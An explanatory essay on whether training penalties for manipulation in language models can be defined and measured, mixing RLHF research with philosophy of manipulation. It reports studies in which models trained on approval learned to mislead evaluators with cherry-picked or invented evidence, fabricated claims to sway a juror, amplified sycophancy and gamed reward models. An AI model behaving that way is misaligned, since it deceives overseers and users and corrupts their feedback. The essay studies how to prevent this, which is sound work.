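# Penalizing manipulation in AI training: can it be defined, measured and checked without punishing honest persuasion?

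## What would a penalty for manipulation have to do?

A manipulation penalty is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's training score when the model's output looks manipulative. It is a proposed fix for a weakness in a common training method, in which a judge rates the model's answers and training makes the approved kind more likely. The judge may approve an answer because it is good or because it manipulated the judge, and training reinforces both kinds of answer. A penalty could separate them, but only if a program can tell manipulative messages from honest, persuasive ones.

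### Training on approval

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model then contains a great deal of information, but it may respond to a question by continuing the text in the style of a web page. Developers therefore train it further, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a book-length account of the standard recipe, which goes as follows.

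The model writes several answers to the same request. An overseer, who may be a person or another model standing in for a person, says which answer is better. Developers collect many such judgements and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes any answer and returns a number: the reward. In the usual version the chance that an overseer prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

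P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, A wins half the time, and if A's reward is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the first model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Then the cycle repeats.

This is no longer the whole of training. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, and persuasive wording won't help bad code pass a good test. But many tasks have no such check. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that rewards learned from preferences remain valuable for open-ended work, with counselling and fiction as their cases.

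### Why persuasion pays

Developers use approval as a stand-in for what they want, and Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective". Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap on small models of the time. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training on approval raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering setup, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. Without being asked to, the models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after training on approval, more than 80% of responses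 earned the top rating, while empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, weasel words and unverified claims all became more frequent on a shopping benchmark.

A short piece of mathematics explains why this needs no bad intent anywhere. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take any trait that an answer may have and ask how training changes its frequency. When the training pressure β is small,

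change in the trait's frequency ≈ β × covariance(trait, reward)

The covariance is calculated over the answers the model would have given before this training. It is positive when answers with the trait tend to score higher than answers without it, and training then makes the trait more common. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true. Shapira and colleagues apply it to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of their test prompts, the reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. If the trait is "convinces the overseer", its covariance with approval is positive almost by definition. Training then produces more of whatever convinces the overseer, which could be sound evidence, or a confident tone if that works just as well and is easier to produce. The incentive to rely on such shortcuts grows as models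 become more persuasive, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI now out-persuades even champion debaters and professional canvassers.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation, on a working definition broad enough to fit most theories, is influence that works by causing or exploiting a fault in how the target thinks or chooses. Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving them evidence and reasons they can examine, and according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), it succeeds only if the evidence survives that examination. Deception gives the target false premises. Coercion changes the target's incentives by threatening or imposing bad consequences. The definitions of deception and coercion follow *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026).

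Definitions of manipulation leave its boundaries unclear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats deception as a special case of manipulation, while other accounts separate the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys the rival theories and finds no agreed one. It gives the hard case of graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which may tell a smoker nothing new and work through emotion, yet are not obviously manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the line between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice.

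### The penalty formula

Written out, the remedy is one line:

training reward = approval − λ × M(message)

M is the manipulation score, say from 0 for a clean message to 1 for a thoroughly manipulative one. The weight λ sets how much manipulation counts against approval. When λ is 0 there is no penalty, and as λ grows, the model earns more reward by giving up more approval to lower M.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, described the problem early on for systems that act only by producing text. They pointed out that faulty training could encourage a system to manipulate a person into giving it better feedback, and that language is a convincing medium for doing so. They suggested that human judgements might be used to penalize manipulative language, provided that the manipulation had not already worked on the judge, and proposed using a different person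 from the one in the conversation. They wrote that attempts to measure manipulation were "still at an early stage" and that nobody had investigated the matter for language agents in particular.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) have since applied the formula in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another model as the juror, and used the shift in the juror's belief as the reward instead of approval. When the juror was hard to persuade, one small model trained on that reward alone went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. Logical argument and fabrication were both associated with larger shifts in belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. The researchers then had a judge model (a language model instructed to grade another model's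 output) look for eleven forbidden strategies in every trial, and they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. Belief was measured from 0 to 1, so each flagged strategy cancelled out the reward for a shift of 30 percentage points. The penalty reduced the forbidden strategies by a little over half, and the models ended up less persuasive. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of the same form from theory. They find that the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy is to subtract λ times an indicator of agreement with the user's false belief.

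So the arithmetic is easy, and the difficulty sits in M. It has to meet three demands:

1. A program can compute it for every output in a training run.
2. It measures manipulation, and not something that merely tends to accompany manipulation.
3. It goes on doing so once a model is training against it.

Training produces too many outputs for people to judge each one carefully. Baldo and colleagues, whose method subtracts 0.5 for each bad habit that a judge model detects, scored 512 outputs at each of 200 steps, or 102,400 outputs in a modest experiment. At the three minutes per answer that Wen and colleagues allowed, one person would need about 5,100 hours to read them. In practice, M therefore has to be a manipulation classifier, a trained or prompted model that scores messages automatically. There is also pressure to make this classifier small. Baldo and colleagues used a large model to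 look for new bad habits in a few dozen outputs every fifth step, but used a smaller, faster model to score every output.

Measuring the right thing is hard because a classifier learns from whatever separates its examples. Wei and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a training set for a related task, telling fabricated evidence from real. The fabricated claims averaged about 10 words and the real items about 33, and a model could have told them apart by length alone, so the team added false items as long as the real ones, along with reworded true ones. Length was a confound, meaning a feature that accompanies the target in the data but doesn't define it. For manipulation, the likely confounds are cues such as appeals to fear, which appear in both scams and fire-safety leaflets.

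Even a classifier that does well on a fixed set of messages may fail once a model is trained against it. When Baldo and colleagues trained on a reward model alone, its score kept climbing while quality on independent benchmarks declined. The reward model gave high scores to faults in the writing, so about 60% of the counselling replies came to begin with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A manipulation classifier will also miss some manipulative messages, and training will favour those messages. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that any practical version of their agreement indicator is noisy, and that optimizing against it risks exploiting its systematic errors.

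### False positives and false negatives

A classifier can flag an honest message as manipulative (a false positive) or let a manipulative message through (a false negative). In a spam filter each mistake affects one message, but in training a systematic mistake changes how the model writes from then on. If the classifier keeps flagging honest warnings because they are frightening, the model will stop giving frightening warnings, including the ones people need. If it keeps missing a subtle form of manipulation, training will still reward the model for the approval that form wins, and the model will use it more relative to the forms the classifier catches.

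### The screening test

A medical puzzle illustrates these errors. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it catches every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. How likely is it that someone who tests positive is ill?

Among 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. So only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive is ill, which is about 2%.

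Most people find this hard to believe. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describe a well-known study in which only 18% of physicians answered a nearly identical question correctly, while 45% said 95%. Those who said 95% seem to have subtracted the 5% error rate from 100% and ignored how rare the disease is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes a related mistake with a real prostate-cancer test. The test comes out positive for about 86% of men with the disease, which tempts people to conclude that a positive result almost certainly means cancer. The 2% figure is a surprising truth, meaning a true conclusion that a listener had good reason to think unlikely before hearing the argument.

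Suppose a patient with a positive result asks a model what it means. Here are four possible replies.

| | Plain | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| **True (2%)** | "A positive result means about a 2% chance that you are ill. Of every 1,000 people tested, about 51 test positive, and one of those is ill." | "Picture a waiting room with 51 frightened people in it, each holding a letter that says 'positive'. Fifty of them are perfectly healthy. One is ill. Your chance of being that one is about 2%." |
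| **False (95%)** | "A positive result means about a 95% chance that you are ill. The test wrongly flags only 5% of healthy people, so a positive result is right 95% of the time." | "Picture a waiting room with 20 frightened people in it, each holding a letter that says 'positive'. One of them is perfectly healthy. Nineteen are ill. Your chance of being one of the nineteen is about 95%." |

Approval alone could easily favour the bottom row. If the physicians in that study were the overseers, and each preferred the reply that matched their own answer, 95% would beat 2% by 45 votes to 18. A reward model fitted to those votes would score the false conclusion about 0.9 higher.

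A good penalty should spare both true replies. The vivid one describes frightened people, but its numbers are right, the reader can check them, and the picture helps the reader see why the answer is so low. The vivid falsehood is the clearest target because it uses the same picture to reinforce a mistake. The plain falsehood is a harder case. A fact check should mark it down whatever its manipulation score, but a model that had made the physicians' mistake in good faith would write the same words as a model exploiting that mistake. Whether M should respond to it depends on how one defines manipulation.

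Now suppose that M has latched on to emotional wording. The figures below are invented, with λ at 0.5.

| Reply | Approval | M | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Vivid truth | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plain falsehood | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Vivid falsehood | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With this penalty, the plain falsehood replaces the vivid one in first place, so the patient still hears 95%, but in calmer language. The most convincing true reply drops to last. If M had flagged only the vivid falsehood, the vivid truth would have ranked first with 0.7.

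The arithmetic of the test also applies to the classifier. If 1 message in 1,000 is manipulative, and a classifier catches every manipulative message but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, then about 50 of every 51 penalties fall on honest messages. Manipulation can be far more common than that during training. In the runs by Wei and colleagues without a penalty, nearly every trial before a stubborn juror eventually contained a fabrication, so most flags there could well be correct. But a penalty that works makes manipulation rarer, and unless the classifier's error rate also falls, a growing share of the penalties will fall on honest messages.

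## What is manipulation, and what would each account have a machine measure?

The plain falsehood in the screening-test example, a calm answer of 95%, counts as manipulation on some theories but not on others. Anyone who builds a classifier takes a side in that dispute, if only by choosing which messages to label as manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with an everyday example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, has failed to persuade her with reasons, and doesn't want to use force. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, threaten to sulk, or heighten a fear she already has about the alternative. People call all of these manipulation, and a theory has to explain what they have in common. Most theories develop one of three ideas: manipulation gets around the target's reason, tricks the target,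 or pressures the target.

### Bypassing reason

Rational persuasion works through a person's reasoning, so it seems natural to define manipulation as influence that bypasses that reasoning. The definition fits the popular (and probably wrong) picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a Coke without deliberating. A classifier built on this definition would need to detect whether the target's deliberation played any part in the outcome.

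Read strictly, though, the definition covers very little. According to the encyclopedia, none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's reason. When he makes her feel guilty, for example, she still weighs her options, and her guilt is one of the things she considers. A parent who buys a phone after a week of nagging has also thought about the decision.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives a case called Election in which the manipulator relies on his victims' reasoning. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He doubts that God exists and that Scripture is true, but he quotes Scripture at rallies so that these voters will think he is one of them. They infer that he shares their values and that this is a reason to vote for him. The tactic would fail if they couldn't draw that inference. The case is also difficult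 for a classifier because a devout candidate could give the same speech word for word.

A looser definition counts any influence by non-rational means as manipulation, whether or not the target also deliberates, so it also covers guilt trips and nagging. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) draws on a similar extension by the philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who includes "reason-countering" influence, which triggers emotions or desires that people are aware of, even if these contradict their reasoned judgement.

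This version is also the easiest to compute. A classifier could look for anything in a message that is neither evidence nor argument. But it would flag the graphic pictures of smoking damage and many appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine how an action would feel to the person affected. Dressing up for a job interview would count too, since a good suit is poor evidence of what someone is like day to day. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds a case that involves no emotion. People often accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation.

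Even if the loose version counted relevant emotions as rational, it wouldn't separate manipulative emotional appeals from legitimate ones. The smoking pictures would then appeal to reason, because fear of lung cancer is a sensible response to a real danger. But so would a swindler who phones to say that your grandson is in jail, because fear would be sensible if he were. Neither appeal would count as "bypassing reason", so the difference between them would have to lie elsewhere.

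Some philosophers therefore keep the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason but drop the claim that it bypasses reason. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit people's capacity to act on reasons in order to undermine their efforts to respond to those reasons well. This account handles Election better, but building a classifier on it requires deciding which reasons the target ought to respond to. Candidates include the reasons people think they have and the reasons they actually have.

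### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. "Covertly" means the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it, even by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Persuasion and coercion are both open, which is why people who learn they were manipulated feel "played" in a way that victims of a threat don't.

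The account works well for deception, such as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. It also seems to cover Election, since the voters don't know that the piety is a tactic. Susser and colleagues also count some framing effects and nudges as manipulation, such as putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria.

Open manipulation is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags for a phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and people being guilt-tripped often know exactly what the other person wants. Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, takes such cases as a reason to define manipulation by the influencer's carelessness rather than by hiddenness. Susser and colleagues reply that overt guilting is probably a failed attempt at covert guilting. On their view, once people know that someone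 is trying to influence them, they can take that into account like any other fact. This reply is plausible for a clumsy seducer but less so for the teenager, who never tried to hide anything and may well get the phone.

A classifier for hidden influence would need information about what the listener noticed about how the message worked on them, and what they could easily have noticed. Neither depends on the wording alone, since an advertising executive may see through a fear appeal that works unnoticed on someone else. Developers couldn't get this information by asking overseers which answers manipulated them, because overseers can report only the influence they noticed. Their labels would include plenty of nagging and flattery but miss the covert influence that Susser and colleagues have in mind.

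### Trickery

Deception leads a person into a false belief. Trickery accounts extend this to other states of mind. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Ideally, people's beliefs are true, and they attend to the relevant ones. Their desires match what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone else's levers away from these settings.

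In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious about layoffs at work, and she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds her about the layoffs so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. The layoffs are a real worry and Jack may say nothing false, but he draws her attention to something that has no bearing on the decision.

Other accounts in this family differ slightly. For Claudia Mills, the manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty mental state must typically be against the target's own interest.

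The trickery account gives the best answer so far to the question about emotion. Suppose someone describes starving children vividly so that the listener will feel sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight. Noggle says this is surely not manipulation, although it is a non-rational influence. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker used it to distract the listener from something more relevant. On this account, no list of inherently manipulative tactics can be right, because the same technique can move a lever towards the ideal or away from it. A list of forbidden strategies, like the eleven that Wei and colleagues penalized in their courtroom experiment, can only be an approximation.

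The usual counterexamples to the trickery account are charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. If a friend credibly threatens to sulk unless you do something, your belief that refusing will be unpleasant is true, and your dread may be appropriate. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months, spends that time earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, and then has to leave the country before telling it. Gorin thinks you were being manipulated all along, even though your beliefs were true and your choices good. A defender of the trickery account could answer that the plotter was trying to produce misplaced trust, which is a faulty state. Even so, the fault lies in the two-month plan, so a classifier that scored each message separately would miss it.

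### Faulty by whose standard?

A trickery account needs a standard for judging whether a state of mind is faulty. Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's own standard and the speaker's, and chooses the speaker's. By that standard, someone who stirs up anger while honestly believing it is called for is not manipulating anyone.

Noggle argues first from a parallel with lying. People lie when they assert something they believe is false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. Second, he argues that a rule against manipulation makes sense only if people can tell when they are breaking it. Speakers know what they believe is true and appropriate, but they may not know what actually is. He also doubts that anyone could write down the objective standard, since reasonable people disagree about how much anger a situation deserves and nobody has an algorithm for relevance.

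A drawback of this account is that it doesn't count sincere people with terrible views as manipulators. A sincere racist who whips up racial fear, for example, is trying to make listeners feel what the racist considers the right emotion. Noggle accepts this and says that we should condemn such a person for the racism. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that an account centred on the influencer must depend partly on whether the influencer's idea of the target's ideal state is valid. Jason Hanna goes further and holds that manipulation requires the state to be faulty in fact. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

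A classifier would need different information for each reading. Suppose a speaker makes a colleague angry. To judge this by the speaker's own standard, Noggle says, we would have to know how angry the speaker thinks the colleague should be, how angry the speaker thinks the colleague already is, and what effect the speaker expects to have. He thinks this is so hard to find out that he recommends teaching people to feel guilty about their own manipulation rather than any system of blame and punishment. Although he was writing about people, a manipulation penalty closely resembles the system he advises against.

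Under the factual standard, the classifier can ignore the speaker's mind, but it needs accurate information about the world. Suppose a frightening message tells a town that the dam above it will fail tonight. If the dam is failing, the residents' belief is true, their fear is proportionate, and they are attending to the right thing. The same message would make all three faulty if the dam were sound, so the score has to depend on whether the conclusion is true. Checking the conclusion is necessary but not always enough, because a speaker can support a true conclusion with invented evidence and leave the listener with false beliefs about that evidence.

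This makes the penalty partly circular. Developers wanted M because overseers sometimes approve false answers, but M now works only if the classifier can recognize false answers that the overseers missed. If it can, a fact check would achieve much of the same result. Otherwise, the true answers it wrongly flags will tend to be surprising ones, because those look false.

### Pressure and mistakes

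Tactics such as nagging and sulking make more sense as pressure. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient whose doctor has made it clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This is not persuasion, and it is not coercion either, because refusing would be awkward and difficult but not overwhelmingly so. On this view, manipulation lies on a scale of pressure between rational persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion, which exerts a great deal.

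The account of manipulation as pressure doesn't cover Iago, who ruins Othello by insinuation, because misdirection requires no pressure. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

A classifier would have to measure how bad a consequence the speaker attaches to refusing. The consequence is often in the text, as in "I'll be so hurt if you don't". But honest warnings also attach bad consequences to refusing. A doctor might warn a patient that the infection will return if they stop the drug, or threaten to be angry if they stop. Both statements have the form "if you don't do this, something bad will happen", but the doctor imposes the consequence only in the second, so a classifier must know who controls the consequence to tell them apart.

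Trickery and pressure each explain about half of the examples, so one response is to count either as manipulation. Kenton and colleagues' early paper on language agents does this, counting an influence as manipulation if it bypasses rational deliberation, produces a faulty mental state, or applies pressure. They don't require intent, and they concede that the definition may be too broad. Combining detectors for the three conditions would also increase false positives. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, and the errors are independent, the combination wrongly flags 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

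Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. This "mistake account" covers both trickery and pressure. Trickery induces mistakes in believing or feeling, like Othello's. According to the account, pressure works when and because the target chooses akratically, which means against their own judgement about what is best. A parent who has decided against the phone, still thinks that the decision was right, and buys it at the tenth request has made a mistake in choosing.

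Whether pressure works this way is disputed. A parent who buys the phone may have sensibly decided that a quiet month is worth the price, yet the teenager's nagging looks just as manipulative. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen is among the critics, and De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation*, announced a September 2026 issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics* in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other.

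*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes manipulation as undermining the target's ability to deliberate, and borrows Noggle's phrase "faulty mental state" for the result. To score a message on the mistake account, a classifier would have to determine what the listener would have judged best without the influence, whether the listener then departed from that judgement or formed a faulty mental state, and whether the influence worked because of that departure or faulty state. The last condition matters in training because overseers who are tired or unfamiliar with the subject will misjudge some honest answers, and those mistakes are not evidence of manipulation.

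### Manipulation without a definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that no single feature defines manipulation. Felicia Ackerman (1995) associates it with features including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but argues that none is necessary or sufficient. Cohen (2025) develops this idea in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* and the book that contains it, arguing that to call something manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well the metaphor fits depends on features such as whether the influence is transparent, whether it exploits a psychological vulnerability, and how far it departs from what people would expect in the situation. Cases range from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation, with no sharp line between them.

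If people apply the word "manipulation" by resemblance to clear cases, then a classifier trained on clear cases seems to learn the concept the way people do, without needing a definition. Its score between 0 and 1 also fits a concept that comes in degrees.

The catch is that clear cases may not settle the unclear ones. Imagine a very simple classifier that looks at two features. E is 1 if a message is emotional and 0 if it isn't. V is 1 if the message exploits a vulnerability and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

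M = a × E + b × V

Suppose that every manipulative example in the training data is an emotional scam, with E and V both 1, and every honest example is a dry explanation, with E and V both 0. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly. Noggle's famine appeal has E = 1 and V = 0, so its score is a, the weight on E, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If emotional wording is easier to detect than exploitation, we should expect a to be large.

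Adding honest emotional messages to the training data would help a lot. With the famine appeal included and correctly labelled, the only weights that fit are a = 0 and b = 1. But someone has to label these messages, and people are least sure what counts as manipulation when an argument is honest and vivid. Cohen finds that rational persuasion and non-argumentative influence are so interwoven that contrasting them doesn't identify manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* likewise calls the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation "hard to sustain in practice". A developer can therefore use examples instead of a definition where annotators agree, but where they disagree, the choice of labels determines what counts as manipulation.

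It is also unclear whether a penalty should cover everything that resembles manipulation. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen uses a concept broad enough to include much of the tact that makes social life bearable, and denies that manipulation is inherently bad. A classifier that applied this concept accurately would penalize a model for putting a nervous person at ease. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and whether that feature is a problem, which for many purposes matters more than agreeing on a definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) tries something similar with four components (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and finds each one difficult to measure.

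| Account | What a classifier would need to know | Does the text alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | Whether the listener's deliberation played any part | No |
| Non-rational influence | Which parts of the message are neither evidence nor argument | Mostly |
| Hidden influence | What the listener noticed, or could easily have noticed, about the influence | No |
| Trickery, by the speaker's standard | What the speaker thinks is true, relevant and appropriate for the listener | No |
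| Trickery, by the facts | Whether the resulting beliefs, emotions and attention are faulty | Only if the classifier already knows the facts |
| Pressure | What cost the speaker imposes for refusing | Sometimes |
| Mistake | Whether the influence worked by making the listener err | No |
| Cluster | How closely the case resembles clear cases across many features | In part |

### Two accounts and the screening test

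Non-rational influence, the account that the text best supports, does badly on the four replies about the screening test. It flags both vivid replies because they describe frightened people in a waiting room, and it passes both plain ones, including the false one. The invented scores in the earlier table follow the same pattern, with the plain 95% first and the vivid 2% last. The true vivid reply is also hard to divide into rational and emotional parts, because its picture of the waiting room contains the numbers the patient needs (51 people, 50 of them healthy).

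The trickery account does much better if the classifier judges replies against the facts and has accurate information about them. Both true replies leave the patient with a correct belief and reason for only modest fear, while the false ones leave a false belief and far too much fear. With M at 0.8 for the false replies and 0 for the true ones, and the approval figures and λ unchanged, the vivid truth scores highest, at 0.7. The plain truth and the vivid falsehood score 0.4 each, and the plain falsehood scores 0.2.

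The plain falsehood may still be an honest error. Noggle's speaker-based version would count it as manipulation if the model had worked out the 2% and written 95% anyway, but not if the model had made the physicians' mistake.

If the classifier makes the physicians' mistake and takes 95% to be the truth, it treats the true replies as false reassurance to a patient who ought to be frightened. The 0.8 then moves to the true replies, which drop to 0.3 for the vivid one and 0 for the plain one. The falsehoods keep their full approval of 0.8 and 0.6. The vivid falsehood beat the vivid truth by 0.1 without any penalty, and it wins by 0.5 with this one.

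## Does exploiting cognitive biases separate manipulation from good communication?

A classifier built on the trickery account needs accurate information about the facts. A criterion based on cognitive biases, meaning predictable errors in how people judge and choose, seems to avoid this requirement, because psychologists have catalogued many biases and a judge model could work from a list. At least one major developer has also included this criterion in the rules that shape its models.

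### The rules in use

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave. The document allows Claude to influence people by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. Claude may also appeal to emotions or self-interest, but only in ways that are "accurate and relevant". It must never convince people that something is true by appealing to their self-interest, as in bribery, or by using "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". So Claude may encourage a smoker to quit by pointing out that quitting would save money, but it may not offer the smoker money to believe that smoking causes cancer.

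Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people by "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", and concede that the line can get "ethically complicated". They call it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects the person to be upset to learn about. Their honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts, so a persuasive essay that a user has asked for doesn't break them. A classifier that saw the essay without the request could misjudge it.

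According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. How Claude interprets "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases" can therefore affect which answers training favours.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 is organized around five values, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and two of them bear on manipulation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

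Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies this to a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The passage also criticizes models that optimize for immediate approval. In an earlier version of the Spec, copied on the developer site CSDN, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves such red lines unchanged.

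Anthropic's rule about biases concerns how an influence works, while OpenAI's value of human agency concerns what the influence does to a person's ability to decide. Only Anthropic's rule looks like something a program could check against a list of techniques.

### The argument

The reasoning behind a bias criterion goes roughly like this:

1. Cognitive biases are systematic departures from good reasoning.
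2. Manipulation works through cognitive biases.
3. Good communication doesn't.
4. So we can tell manipulation from good communication by checking whether a message works through a bias.

Saying that a message "works through a bias" is ambiguous. A bias is an error, but the mental habit behind it often gives the right answer, and the message could be using the habit where it works or where it fails. For example, people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. This works well for dog breeds, but it makes plane crashes seem more common than they are, because crashes get far more news coverage than safe landings.

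Some manipulation also seems to work without exploiting a bias. Gorin's insincere candidate, who quotes Scripture to win religious voters, relies on an inference that would be sensible if he were sincere. But the biggest problem for a penalty on exploiting biases is the claim that good communication doesn't rely on them, because if that is false, the penalty will punish good communication too.

Every message has an order, a frame and a choice of examples, and all three affect people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon can't avoid influencing patients by giving both figures, because one has to come first.

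Anthropic's own example of honest comfort depends on this kind of choice. A user whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Askell and colleagues suggest Claude could point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that the grief reflects how much they cared, rather than claim that nothing could have been done. Claude chooses what to emphasize because of how a grieving person will take it, and few people would want a penalty for manipulation to stop that.

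### Counting patients

The clearest case of communication that is better because it suits human habits of thought is the screening test. A patient who has only the percentages (0.1% of people ill, every case caught, 5% of healthy people wrongly flagged) has to work out

(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

The plain true reply gives counts per 1,000 people instead, which leaves a much easier sum:

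1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 0.02

The counts already include how rare the disease is, so the reader can't forget to allow for it. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested the difference in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). They gave 60 students fifteen problems of this type, including one about breast cancer screening, and varied only the format of the numbers. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with standard percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. A shorter version of each format, which left less to calculate, raised the figures to 28% and 50%.

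Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think human minds are adapted to counts because people have always learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time. Others think counts make it obvious that the one ill person is among the 51 who tested positive. Either way, a writer who says "1 in 51" has picked the wording for its psychological effect, which is that more readers get the answer right.

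A defender of the bias criterion could reply that counts draw on a strength rather than exploit a weakness, and that they remove a bias, the tendency to ignore how rare the disease is. That is fair in this case, but the same format can also mislead. Kimihiko Yamagishi, in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), found that people rated a cancer as riskier when told that it kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people than when told that it kills 24.14 out of every 100. They responded to the size of the first number and paid too little attention to the second. A model could use counts in this way to alarm a patient.

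A classifier therefore can't treat the use of counts as always a strength or always a weakness, because whether the technique helps depends on the numbers in the message and on what the reader ends up believing.

### Nudges as reasons

The dispute over framing is part of a larger one about nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone deliberately adds to a choice so that people will choose better. Critics object that many nudges are manipulative because they work through biases.

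The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), replies that nudges of this kind often give people reasons. When an employer enrols staff in a pension by default, the default is partly a recommendation, since employers tend to choose the sensible option. An employee who stays enrolled is responding to evidence about what a better-informed party thinks. The surgeon's choice of frame can also be evidence of this kind. A doctor who favoured the operation would tend to say "ninety per cent survive", so a patient who becomes more willing on hearing it may not be making a mistake.

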